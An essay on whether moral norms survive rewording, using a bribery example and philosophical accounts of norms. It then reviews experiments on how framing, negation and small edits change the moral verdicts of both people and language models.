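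Showing the official both descriptions doesn't reveal whether he misclassified the payment or his norm was inactive, since he would refuse in either case. An interviewer could instead ask him, just after he has paid, what kind of payment it was. If he denies that it was a bribe, he misclassified it. If he readily says it was and looks embarrassed, either his norm was inactive or another motive outweighed it. The interviewer could then present the "fee" again when refusing has no drawback. If he first paid because of the hospital's need, he should now refuse, but if his norm was inactive, it should stay inactive and he should pay again.

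### Norms that depend on cues and expectations

In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Bicchieri imagines a culture where many people have strong personal norms against corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is common. Knowing that someone condemns corruption would probably not let us predict whether he will bribe an official. She thinks we could predict this better if we knew which cues were present.

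In Bicchieri's account, people often follow norms without deliberating. They quickly compare a new situation with ones they remember and put it into a category, which activates a rule for how to behave. The same person may therefore follow different norms depending on how she understands the situation. A name like "facilitation fee" could influence an official by suggesting a category before he has thought about the payment. Bicchieri and McNally (2018), in *Shrieking Sirens*, describe the categories as schemata, which are organised bodies of knowledge about kinds of people and events, and argue that particular schemata trigger particular norms.

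This part of the account resembles priming, which has replicated poorly. But priming experiments mostly used incidental cues, such as the dirty desk mentioned in a post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog. The name of a payment is part of the description the official is judging, so its influence on him is less surprising.

Bicchieri also distinguishes social norms from moral rules by their dependence on expectations. People prefer to follow a social norm provided they expect enough others to follow it too. Bicchieri and Sontuoso's *Game theoretic accounts of norms* adds a condition about normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. A moral rule doesn't necessarily depend on these expectations. Someone with a moral rule against bribery may refuse to pay a bribe even if all his colleagues pay.

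The official's norm could be conditional in two ways. The word "bribe" might be what makes him think of the rule, or he might follow the rule "refuse such payments if my colleagues refuse them" and take "facilitation fee" to be the name of something everybody pays. In the second case he has followed the same rule under both names, and only his beliefs about his colleagues have changed, much as the name "Community Game" can change what players expect of each other. He might then change his mind if told how many of his colleagues pay, even if seeing both descriptions didn't change it.

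A theorist who can always say that a norm was inactive can explain away any behaviour. Bicchieri (2012), in *Habits of the Mind*, accepts that norms become active only under certain conditions, and that even active norms compete with other influences. But she also holds that researchers must show that norms have predictable effects. In the official's case, researchers would have to say in advance which names for the payment, and which circumstances, should make him refuse. If he then pays after hearing a word that was supposed to activate the norm, we have some reason to doubt that he has it.

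### A norm as a set of dispositions

In the third premise, a person either holds a norm or doesn't. Bicchieri draws on a long philosophical tradition of treating beliefs and desires as dispositions, so that a person who has one can be expected to show it in the right circumstances. Her example is a man who tells the truth out of habit. Until somebody asks what he would do in a world of liars, he doesn't realize that he would start lying too. His preference for honesty had always depended on other people's honesty. She adds that dispositions need not be stable, and cites Tversky and Kahneman's work on framing as evidence that a small change of context can reverse a preference.

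The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to fit a certain profile of dispositions well enough. The profile includes what a person would say, do and feel, and which conclusions she would draw. Someone who fits only part of it is in between believing and not believing, and there may be no hidden fact that would settle which she does.

The same account works well for norms. The official would say that bribery is wrong, feel disgust at a minister who took bribes, report a colleague who did, and refuse anything called a bribe. But he would also pay a facilitation fee, so he fits most but not all of the profile of a person with a norm against bribery.

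Whether he holds the norm depends on how much of the profile is required. If holding it requires the complete profile, including refusal under every name, the universal version is true by definition. If most of the profile is enough, he holds the norm, and his payment counts against the universal version. The second standard is closer to how we ordinarily talk. We would say that a man who had refused to pay bribes for thirty years was against bribery, even if he had once paid one because it had a well-chosen name.

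The fourth premise still needs some care, because a euphemism might prevent a norm from affecting what a person does without removing the norm. Similarly, a glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it doesn't break when somebody drops it. The official's case then shows that his norm's effect on what he does depends on wording, but leaves open whether its existence does too. Anyone who wants to predict which payments he will make needs to know about that effect.

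### Philosophers who knew about framing

People might apply their norms more consistently if they knew about framing effects and took time to think. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this on professional philosophers. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

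Each participant chose between a safe programme and a gamble for two disasters, an unusual disease that would kill 800 people and a nuclear accident that would kill 600. The outcomes were given as lives saved for one disaster and as deaths for the other. In the first case they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were given as deaths and 32% when they were given as lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. Between 47% and 89% of philosophers would therefore have chosen differently under the other description. The shift is about 1.27 on the bell-curve scale, nearly as large as the one Tversky and Kahneman found among students.

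Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged half of the participants to reflect by asking them to consider other ways of describing each case and making them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took nearly twice as long, but the framing effect didn't shrink. It was also no smaller among the 62% of philosophers who were familiar with framing effects, the 26% who said they already had a stable opinion on the matter, or the 13% who claimed expertise in it. Some of these groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of expertise.

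When participants read a second case with the opposite description, their choices were closer to an even split than those of people who read that description first. Some were apparently trying to be consistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think this also counts against Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If people read the words that way, they should have done so in the second case too, and experts presumably knew that the numbers were exact.

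These results are evidence against the idea that reflection removes framing effects, but they don't show that a norm changed with the wording. The philosophers, like Tversky and Kahneman's students, may have had no rule about gambling with lives, just as the official may never have had a norm against small payments.

The trolley cases in the same experiment involve the doctrine of double effect, an established principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Participants rated two acts from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was flipping a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, and the other was pushing or dropping a person into its path. Flipping the switch was rated 3.2 on average by those who read about it first and 4.2 by those who had just read about the pushing or dropping. Among philosophy professors who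 specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally bad when the switch came first, and 56% when it came second.

But the order barely affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine itself, which 59% did after one order and 62% after the other. The order changed how they applied the doctrine to cases more than whether they accepted it, as we should expect if the cause lies in how people classify a case or in what it brings to mind.

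This evidence has two weaknesses. First, an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases changed philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine by 16 percentage points, so endorsement may be less steady than the later figures suggest. Second, the evidence concerns the order of the cases, not their wording. It shows that a person can keep a principle while her verdicts vary for an irrelevant reason, but other experiments would have to show that wording has the same effect.

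### The same question twice

People also change their verdicts when the wording stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, mostly British, to judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. About a week later, the same people judged the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed to make the earlier answers harder to remember.

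On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale, from "should do it" to "should not do it" or the reverse. These reversals were usually large, about 3.6 points on a seven-point scale, but 46% of people reversed none of their verdicts. Reversals were least common (8%) in the case of a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for his organs, and most common (20%) in the case of someone who could redirect poisonous gas from five workers to one. So people were steadier where the prohibition on killing is clearest.

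Most of the new verdicts didn't last, though they should have if people had reversed their verdicts because they had thought of a good argument. When 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had already reversed a verdict had about five times the odds of reversing it again. People who said that reflection or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only about 19% of the reversals.

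In an earlier version of the research, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) expected judgments about dilemmas to be less stable than judgments about general moral statements, but found them similarly stable. The deliberate difficulty of the dilemmas may therefore not explain the instability.

Within a single kind of problem, people do answer harder choices less consistently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had 404 people choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the considerations were more evenly balanced. The rate of reversal between two occasions would be higher. If a person departs from her usual answer 20% of the time at random,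 any two of her answers will differ about 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

If 14% of verdicts reverse under a new wording, and 14% also reverse when the wording stays the same, the new wording may have had no effect.

The direction of the changes helps to separate random change from the effect of wording. If people change their answers at random and the overall shares stay steady, as many move one way as the other. When McKenzie and colleagues gave people both versions of the disease problem, about 20% switched in the usual direction and about 4% in the opposite one. Random change could account for 4% each way, or 8% in total. The wording is the obvious candidate to explain the other 16 points. Random change within one sitting is probably less than over a week, but the week-long studies didn't measure it.

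A fifth possibility, then, is that the official would have paid on Tuesday and refused on Thursday, whatever his agent had called the money. One payment can't rule this out.

### Whether correction shows that the norm was there

Defenders of stable norms can point out that people often correct themselves. When the official sees both descriptions, he may say that he should never have paid, and he could hardly have corrected himself by a norm he didn't have. A cashier who gives the wrong change and fixes it when a customer complains knew how to subtract all along, and the official may have made the same kind of mistake.

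This reply is reasonable, but it also helps the other side. If the official held the norm all along, the third premise is true. A rewording then changed what he did while he held the norm, so the universal version is false, unless holding a norm requires nothing more than endorsing it. The reply does protect the recognition version, because on that version people apply their norms correctly once they see that two descriptions are equivalent.

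It also assumes that people correct themselves towards the norm, when they may only be trying to be consistent. Participants in the trolley experiment judged flipping the switch more harshly after reading about the push, and were then more likely to rate the two acts equally bad. If one settled view of the two acts had guided them, they should have given the same pair of ratings in either order. To test for this, a study should show some officials the word "bribe" first and others "facilitation fee" first. If nearly all of them end up refusing, the norm against bribery is the likely cause. If they stick to whatever they decided first, they want to be consistent and may have no settled norm about such payments.

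Seeing two things side by side is also not a neutral way to find out what someone really thinks. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants in which the ranking of two actions could reverse depending on how people evaluated them. If judging two acts together can produce a different ranking from judging them one at a time, a defender needs a reason to prefer the joint judgment. There is a good reason in the official's case, because seeing both names lets him notice that they refer to a single payment. That reason is weaker when the two cases really differ.

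Correction is often incomplete. Stanley and Neck's participants still judged bribery and fraud more mildly after translating the euphemism into plain words. An earlier experiment tested four kinds of moral framing effect on the same people, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concluded that its results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

A defender can answer that the people who didn't correct themselves had no norm in that range. Averages can't refute this. Suppose a euphemism makes a bribe seem one point less severe, and translating it into plain words reduces the gap to 0.4 points. Everybody may have corrected 60% of the way, or 60% of people may have corrected completely and the other 40%, who never objected much to such payments, not at all. Only the first possibility would be awkward for the recognition version, because people who applied the norm and knew what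 they were judging would still have judged it by its name. Even then, many of them might still have called the payment wrong and changed only how wrong they thought it was.

To find out whether people held the norm throughout, a researcher would have to follow individuals. She could first select people who condemn a plainly described bribe twice, a week apart, which would show that they have the norm and that their verdicts are stable. She could then describe the same payment as a "facilitation fee", ask them to confirm that it is a bribe, and have them judge it again. If some confirmed it and still approved of the payment, it would be hard to argue that they lacked the norm.

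## People and language models given the same rewordings

Retesting the same people from one week to the next is slow, and they may remember their first answers. Language models are easier to retest. A researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each time in a new session with no record of the others, and measure how often its verdict changes even though the wording is the same.

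A verdict is form-sensitive if it changes when someone rewords a description without changing its meaning. This is an error, and so is keeping the same verdict when an edit changes the meaning in a way that matters. For example, someone who admires a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners as much as one to free wrongfully convicted prisoners has probably missed such a change. Researchers need to test for both errors, because a system that gave every act the same rating would never be form-sensitive.

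### Reversing a yes-or-no question

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put the same moral questions to people and language models in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that their first experiment compared 285 Americans with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, all models from about 2024. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people.

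The second experiment, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. For example, if a nurse must either report a colleague or keep quiet, someone who answers "yes" to "Should she report him?" should answer "no" to "Should she keep quiet?" The models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so their advice depended on the wording. People's answers stayed fairly stable. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, GPT-4o was an exception.

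In a third experiment, Cheung and her colleagues used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked both about doing something and about not doing it. 404 Media reports that people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between "yes" and "no", while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

People leaned less than the models on these dilemmas, but they can lean just as far on other questions. In Rugg's survey about "forbid" and "allow", respondents with an opinion leaned towards "no" by 21 points, which is well within the models' range.

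Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, objects that reversing a question doesn't show what caused the answer. A model that answers no to both versions may have judged the act differently, or it may be biased toward the word "no" or toward whichever option is listed last. Huang separated these possibilities in 1.35 million trials with ten models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna.

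Let d be the share of answers endorsing a course of action when "yes" expresses the endorsement, minus the share when "no" does. A model that ignores the form of the question has a d of 0. Huang measured d with "yes" printed first (d₁) and with "no" printed first (d₂). A preference for a word affects both in the same direction, and a preference for a position affects them in opposite directions, so

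word effect = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

position effect = (d₁ − d₂) / 2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without extended reasoning, had the largest bias, with a d₁ of −0.91. It favoured the word "no" (a word effect of −0.70) and the option printed last (a position effect of −0.21). These effects imply a d₂ of −0.49. The estimates are based on incomplete data because Huang could not decode all of the model's answers, but the bias is too large to dismiss.

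Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear preference for the affirmative verdict, as expected if its bias came from the word and the position. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna had an ordinary yes-or-no gap of only −0.08, but under neutral labels it leaned towards approving when asked whether it approved and towards opposing when asked whether it opposed. This effect was 0.42 on the same scale, the largest of its kind in the study, and it persisted when Huang changed the labels again. Apparently, two opposite tendencies can cancel out in a test that simply reverses the question.

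Huang's objection therefore explains the largest biases well, but it doesn't show that every model is free of bias toward one kind of verdict. Huang also didn't retest the models that Cheung and colleagues used.

Other results suggest that the models' judgments were steadier than their yes-or-no answers. When Huang asked for ratings on scales that differed in length, direction and wording, the answers for a given dilemma varied by only 0.10 to 0.21, whereas the largest yes-or-no bias was about 0.9. The models also stated their decisions in free text, which two other models classified. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the responses, and the decisions matched the ratings closely, with a median correlation of 0.87. This resembles Holleman's account of "forbid" and "allow". But Huang never reworded the dilemmas themselves, so the models might still have judged an act differently if it had been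 given a milder name.

### Close decisions are easier to tip

The form of a question should matter most when a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes this with the equation

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

where p is the probability of endorsing a course, θ is how strongly the model favours that course on a scale from −1 to 1, m is how far the form of the question pushes it, and s is how gradually its answers shift as θ passes zero. The sign before m depends on which form the question takes.

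Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model is exactly undecided, it endorses the course 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other. If θ is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. The wording has the same strength in both cases, but it rarely changes the verdict when the model already leans strongly one way.

A model can therefore look robust because the test contained only easy questions. The answer word barely affected GPT-5.4-mini even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small overall bias, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and in Huang's equation its small total is the sum of two large effects in opposite directions.

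The same problem affects comparisons with people, because the same text can be a harder test for one group than for the other. If a dilemma divides people but a model strongly favors one answer, the people will seem more sensitive to wording even if both are equally easy to influence.

### Retelling an everyday conflict

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. They could also give no verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that every one preserved the central conflict.

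Surface edits, such as changing the weather or adding an irrelevant sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat most of these flips as noise, because three identical runs gave differing verdicts on 4% to 13% of the unedited posts. That comparison probably overstates the noise a little. A flip means that one new verdict differs from the majority of the three runs, and a single run usually matches the majority. If two verdicts compete, chance alone should produce flips at one third to two thirds of the rate at which the three runs differ, or roughly 3% to 6% on average. Surface edits may therefore have a small effect of their own. Some of them removed a sentence, which could occasionally matter to the case.

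Changing the narrator's viewpoint had a much larger effect, flipping 24.3% of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3%, and retelling it in the first person without the forum's vocabulary flipped 21.3%. The rate ranged from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5-72B.

These flips may not all be failures. A person who tells a story about himself may be leaving something out, while a story in the third person sounds like an impartial report, so the viewpoint can indicate how far to trust the account. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also adapted their instructions to each format, and changes to the instructions alone could change verdicts. With the posts unedited, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%.

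One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits made the narrator sound more confident. A man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. When he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four models blamed nobody and the fourth blamed his girlfriend. When he ended by declaring that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him. The ending gives some evidence about his attitude, but not about what he did. Many people would presumably also find him less sympathetic, but the study did not include human participants.

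Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to separate the effect of framing from that of ordinary paraphrase. They described the same cases in terms of different values, nearer or more distant consequences, or more vivid actions, using framings that favoured the option a model had not originally chosen. In their main experiments, on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (small by current standards), the framings flipped 28.6% of decisions on average. Plain paraphrases flipped about 18%, going by the averages in their table, so a large part of the instability was not due to framing.

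Value-laden descriptions had the strongest effect, flipping between 36% and 47% of decisions, depending on the model. But these were loose paraphrases. One replaced "a post with harmful ideology" with "a contested idea raising an open debate", which leaves out that the post is harmful. Vivid descriptions, which stayed closer to the original, flipped no more decisions than plain paraphrases. Hwang and colleagues had no human respondents.

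A model's answers can also depend on the writing task that contains the question. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Some questions compared countries, and others compared outcomes such as lives saved in different regions. The implied exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47, and changing the task had a far larger effect than paraphrasing the question.

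This resembles Bicchieri's view that a situation helps determine which norm a person follows. But a writer may express opinions that suit a genre without holding them, and a model that does so hasn't necessarily changed its verdict. People writing the same four pieces might well vary too, but this study had no human group either.

### When a model overlooks the word "not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals about 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. Some prompts proposed that he should rob the store and others that he should not. Anyone who agrees with one proposal should disagree with the other.

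Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as support for the act. These are the average results for all 14 dilemmas and for the robbery:

| Models | All dilemmas, "should" | All dilemmas, "should not" | Robbery, "should" | Robbery, "should not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models (1 to 4 billion parameters) | 24% | 77% | 52% | 100% |
| US commercial | 25% | 34% | 40% | 98% |
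| Mostly commercial Chinese models | 37% | 21% | 25% | 41% |

The US models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They are unlikely to have really favoured robbing the store 98% of the time when the statement was "He should not rob the store". A model that answered "disagree" may have been rejecting the robbery rather than the statement. It had to answer before writing any reasoning, so it had no chance to correct any such mistake.

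Disagreeing with "should not" isn't the same as supporting an act, because someone can think the act permissible without recommending it. Elkins and Chun therefore had two people read 198 of the responses. Of the 102 that had been counted as support, 39 did not really support the act, and in 25 of these the reasoning opposed it. After weighting the sample, Elkins and Chun estimate that the models really supported the act in 34% of responses to "should" and 26% of responses to "should not". The human coding covers few responses, but it reverses the effect found by the simpler count, in which support rose from about 28% to 42% with all 16 models weighted equally.

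A model that disagrees with both proposals has missed a change of meaning, because its answer stays the same when "not" reverses the question. But if we infer a verdict on the robbery from each answer, the verdict seems to have changed. The same is true of a model that answers no to every question. With yes-or-no answers, a missed change in the question can therefore look like a judgment of the act that changes with the wording.

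No human respondents answered the paired proposals. People also have trouble with negatives, so a fair comparison would show them the same bare sentences and require equally quick answers.

### An elderly mosquito

Schröder and colleagues tested directly whether moral ratings change when a small edit alters a scenario's meaning. They took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research, edited them, and had 374 Americans rate either the original or the edited versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments.

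These are some of the average ratings:

| Original and edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the elevator door on an "elderly neighbor"; an "elderly mosquito" | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Campaigns to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners; "rightfully" convicted | 2.60 to −1.35 | 3.86 to 3.81 |
| Sets traps to kill "stray cats"; "rats" | −2.78 to 1.24 | −3.96 to −1.59 |
| Drives "an hour" out of the way to help a friend; "a second" | 3.14 to 3.01 | 3.78 to 3.76 |

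People stopped condemning the man in the elevator once they learned that he had shut out a mosquito, but GPT-4o-mini's answers still condemned him almost as strongly. Changing cats to rats did affect its answers, though they remained disapproving. People don't respond to every difference either. In the last row, they thought almost as well of someone who drove one second out of the way as of someone who drove an hour.

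Across the 30 scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the edited ones, so a test with only familiar wording would not have shown how far the models diverged from people.

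The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the models saw examples of other scenarios with ratings before they answered. This may have encouraged them to treat a strange sentence as a familiar one with a mistake in it. Schröder and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling both people and models that surprising words were not errors. Some edited scenarios, such as helping a neighbour paint his dog, are so odd that it's unclear what a good answer would be, and people often disagreed about them. But the difference between rightful and wrongful convictions is clear.

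The models are old, and none of the other studies here repeats these scenarios on newer ones. The closest evidence comes from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, in which Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, dilemmas where someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. They then changed the context by replacing strangers with family members, describing the suffering more vividly, or spelling out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent.

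Changing strangers to family members alters the facts in a way that many people think matters morally. The other two changes mainly emphasise what the reader could already work out. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The models therefore responded to the edits, although Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes for comparison.

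They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. People's answers shifted by 12.2 points when the dilemma involved someone close to them, 10.5 when the description was emotional, and 8.3 when it emphasised consequences. Most models' answers shifted most when the description emphasised consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the exceptions, responding more to emotion and relationships.

The order of the three human figures is uncertain. If every participant judged all 20 scenarios, each version received about 660 judgments, and the margin of error for a difference between two versions is at least 5 points. The gap between 12.2 and 8.3 is 3.9 points, which is within that margin.

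Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether people and models changed their verdicts on the same scenarios. GPT-4o-mini was one of the models that agreed best with people on the unaltered dilemmas, and its changes correlated with theirs at 0.28 to 0.50 across the three kinds of rewording. The range for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.09 to 0.40. With at most 20 scenarios, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance. The resemblance is therefore moderate at best, and a model that shares people's initial verdicts doesn't necessarily change them for the same reasons.

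### Whether the same features matter to both

Few of these studies compare people and models directly:

| Study | What changed | Some of the models, with approximate dates | People given the same changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues | Direction of the question | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 (2024) | Yes |
| Huang | Direction, answer order and labels | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Luna (2026) | None |
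| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Details, viewpoint and instructions | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | None |
| Hwang and colleagues | Values, timing and vividness | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | None |
| Trhlik and colleagues | Surrounding task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | None |
| Elkins and Chun | "Should" to "should not" | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | None |
| Schröder and colleagues | A few words that alter the meaning | GPT-4o-mini (2024), Centaur (2025) | Yes |
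| Sauter and Schirmer | Relationships, emotion and consequences | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Yes, for 20 scenarios |

The studies with the newest models have no human group. None of the eight studies gave models the main human experiments either, such as the euphemisms for bribery or the game in which keeping 50 cents is called stealing. Comparing flip rates from models with those from people can't fill this gap, because the tasks differ. A 24% flip rate in models came from choosing among five verdicts about quarrels, while the 14% of human verdicts that reversed within a week were ratings of dilemmas about sacrificing one life for five.

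The available evidence suggests that people and models both respond to the relationship between the people in a story and to the emphasis on suffering or consequences. The answer word, its position on the page and the placement of instructions also strongly affect models. People show similar effects in surveys, but reversing the question affected them much less than it affected models in Cheung and colleagues' experiments. People were also far better than the models of 2024 at noticing when a small edit changed what somebody had done.

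Deliberation may affect people and models differently. Asking philosophers to reflect did not shrink the framing effect in the disease problem. But allowing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason before answering reduced its yes-or-no gap by 0.70, from −0.91 to about −0.21. In Elkins and Chun's experiment, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 varied less than half as much across framings as the version without reasoning. The models' framing effects look like errors in handling the question, which reasoning can correct.

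Reasoning doesn't make models stable in general, though. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed, and in Huang's experiments reasoning removed some effects of the answer format but not others. Without an experiment that gives people and models the same task and the same time to think, it is too early to say that reflection reduces framing effects in models but not in people.

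### What a faithful imitation would do

Some researchers want models to stand in for human participants, and Centaur was built for this purpose. A psychologist might use such a model to try out an experiment on euphemisms before paying for real participants. If the model judges a "bribe" and a "soft commission" identically, it will wrongly predict that the wording has no effect. A good imitation of people should judge the soft commission a little more mildly and show the usual effects of wording in the money game and the disease problem.

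A model that simulates people would also have to change its answers about as often as they do. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the same people both versions of the disease problem, 71% chose the sure option under one description and 55% under the other, and roughly a quarter changed their answer. A model could match both percentages by answering each version independently, but it would then change its answer 48% of the time (0.71 × 0.45 + 0.29 × 0.55), about twice as often as the people did.

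In their fourth experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the original model, trained only to continue text; Centaur, trained to imitate people; and a chatbot, tuned to please them. Dolan reports that the chatbot leaned strongly towards inaction and towards "no", while the other two did not. Maier, one of the researchers, concludes that the effort to make the model a well-behaved chatbot introduced these biases. That is plausible, but a model that answered at random would also show no lean towards "no", so the absence of this bias doesn't prove that Centaur imitates people well.

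Centaur's results on the edited scenarios are a further reason for caution. Despite extensive training on human responses, its ratings moved barely further than Llama's. It avoided a bias that people mostly lack but still missed changes that people notice, and a model must get both right to imitate people.

Sensitivity to wording helps a model stand in for people in experiments, but it is a defect in a model that gives advice. If two officials describe the same payment to a chatbot, one as a "bribe" and the other as a "facilitation fee", they should get the same advice once the facts are clear. The advice must still differ when a fee really is lawful, so a developer can't produce good advice just by making the model's answers harder to change.

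A model that imitated what people think after seeing both descriptions side by side would partly combine the two aims. It would show fewer framing effects, but some would remain, because many people see nothing wrong with answering the two versions of the disease problem differently. To make the model fully consistent, a developer would have to override the considered opinion of some of the people it imitates.

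A single system could still serve both purposes if its users asked separate questions. It should predict a slightly milder reaction to a "soft commission" than to a "bribe" when a user asks how many people would accept it, but it should give the same answer for both terms when a user asks whether an official may take the money.
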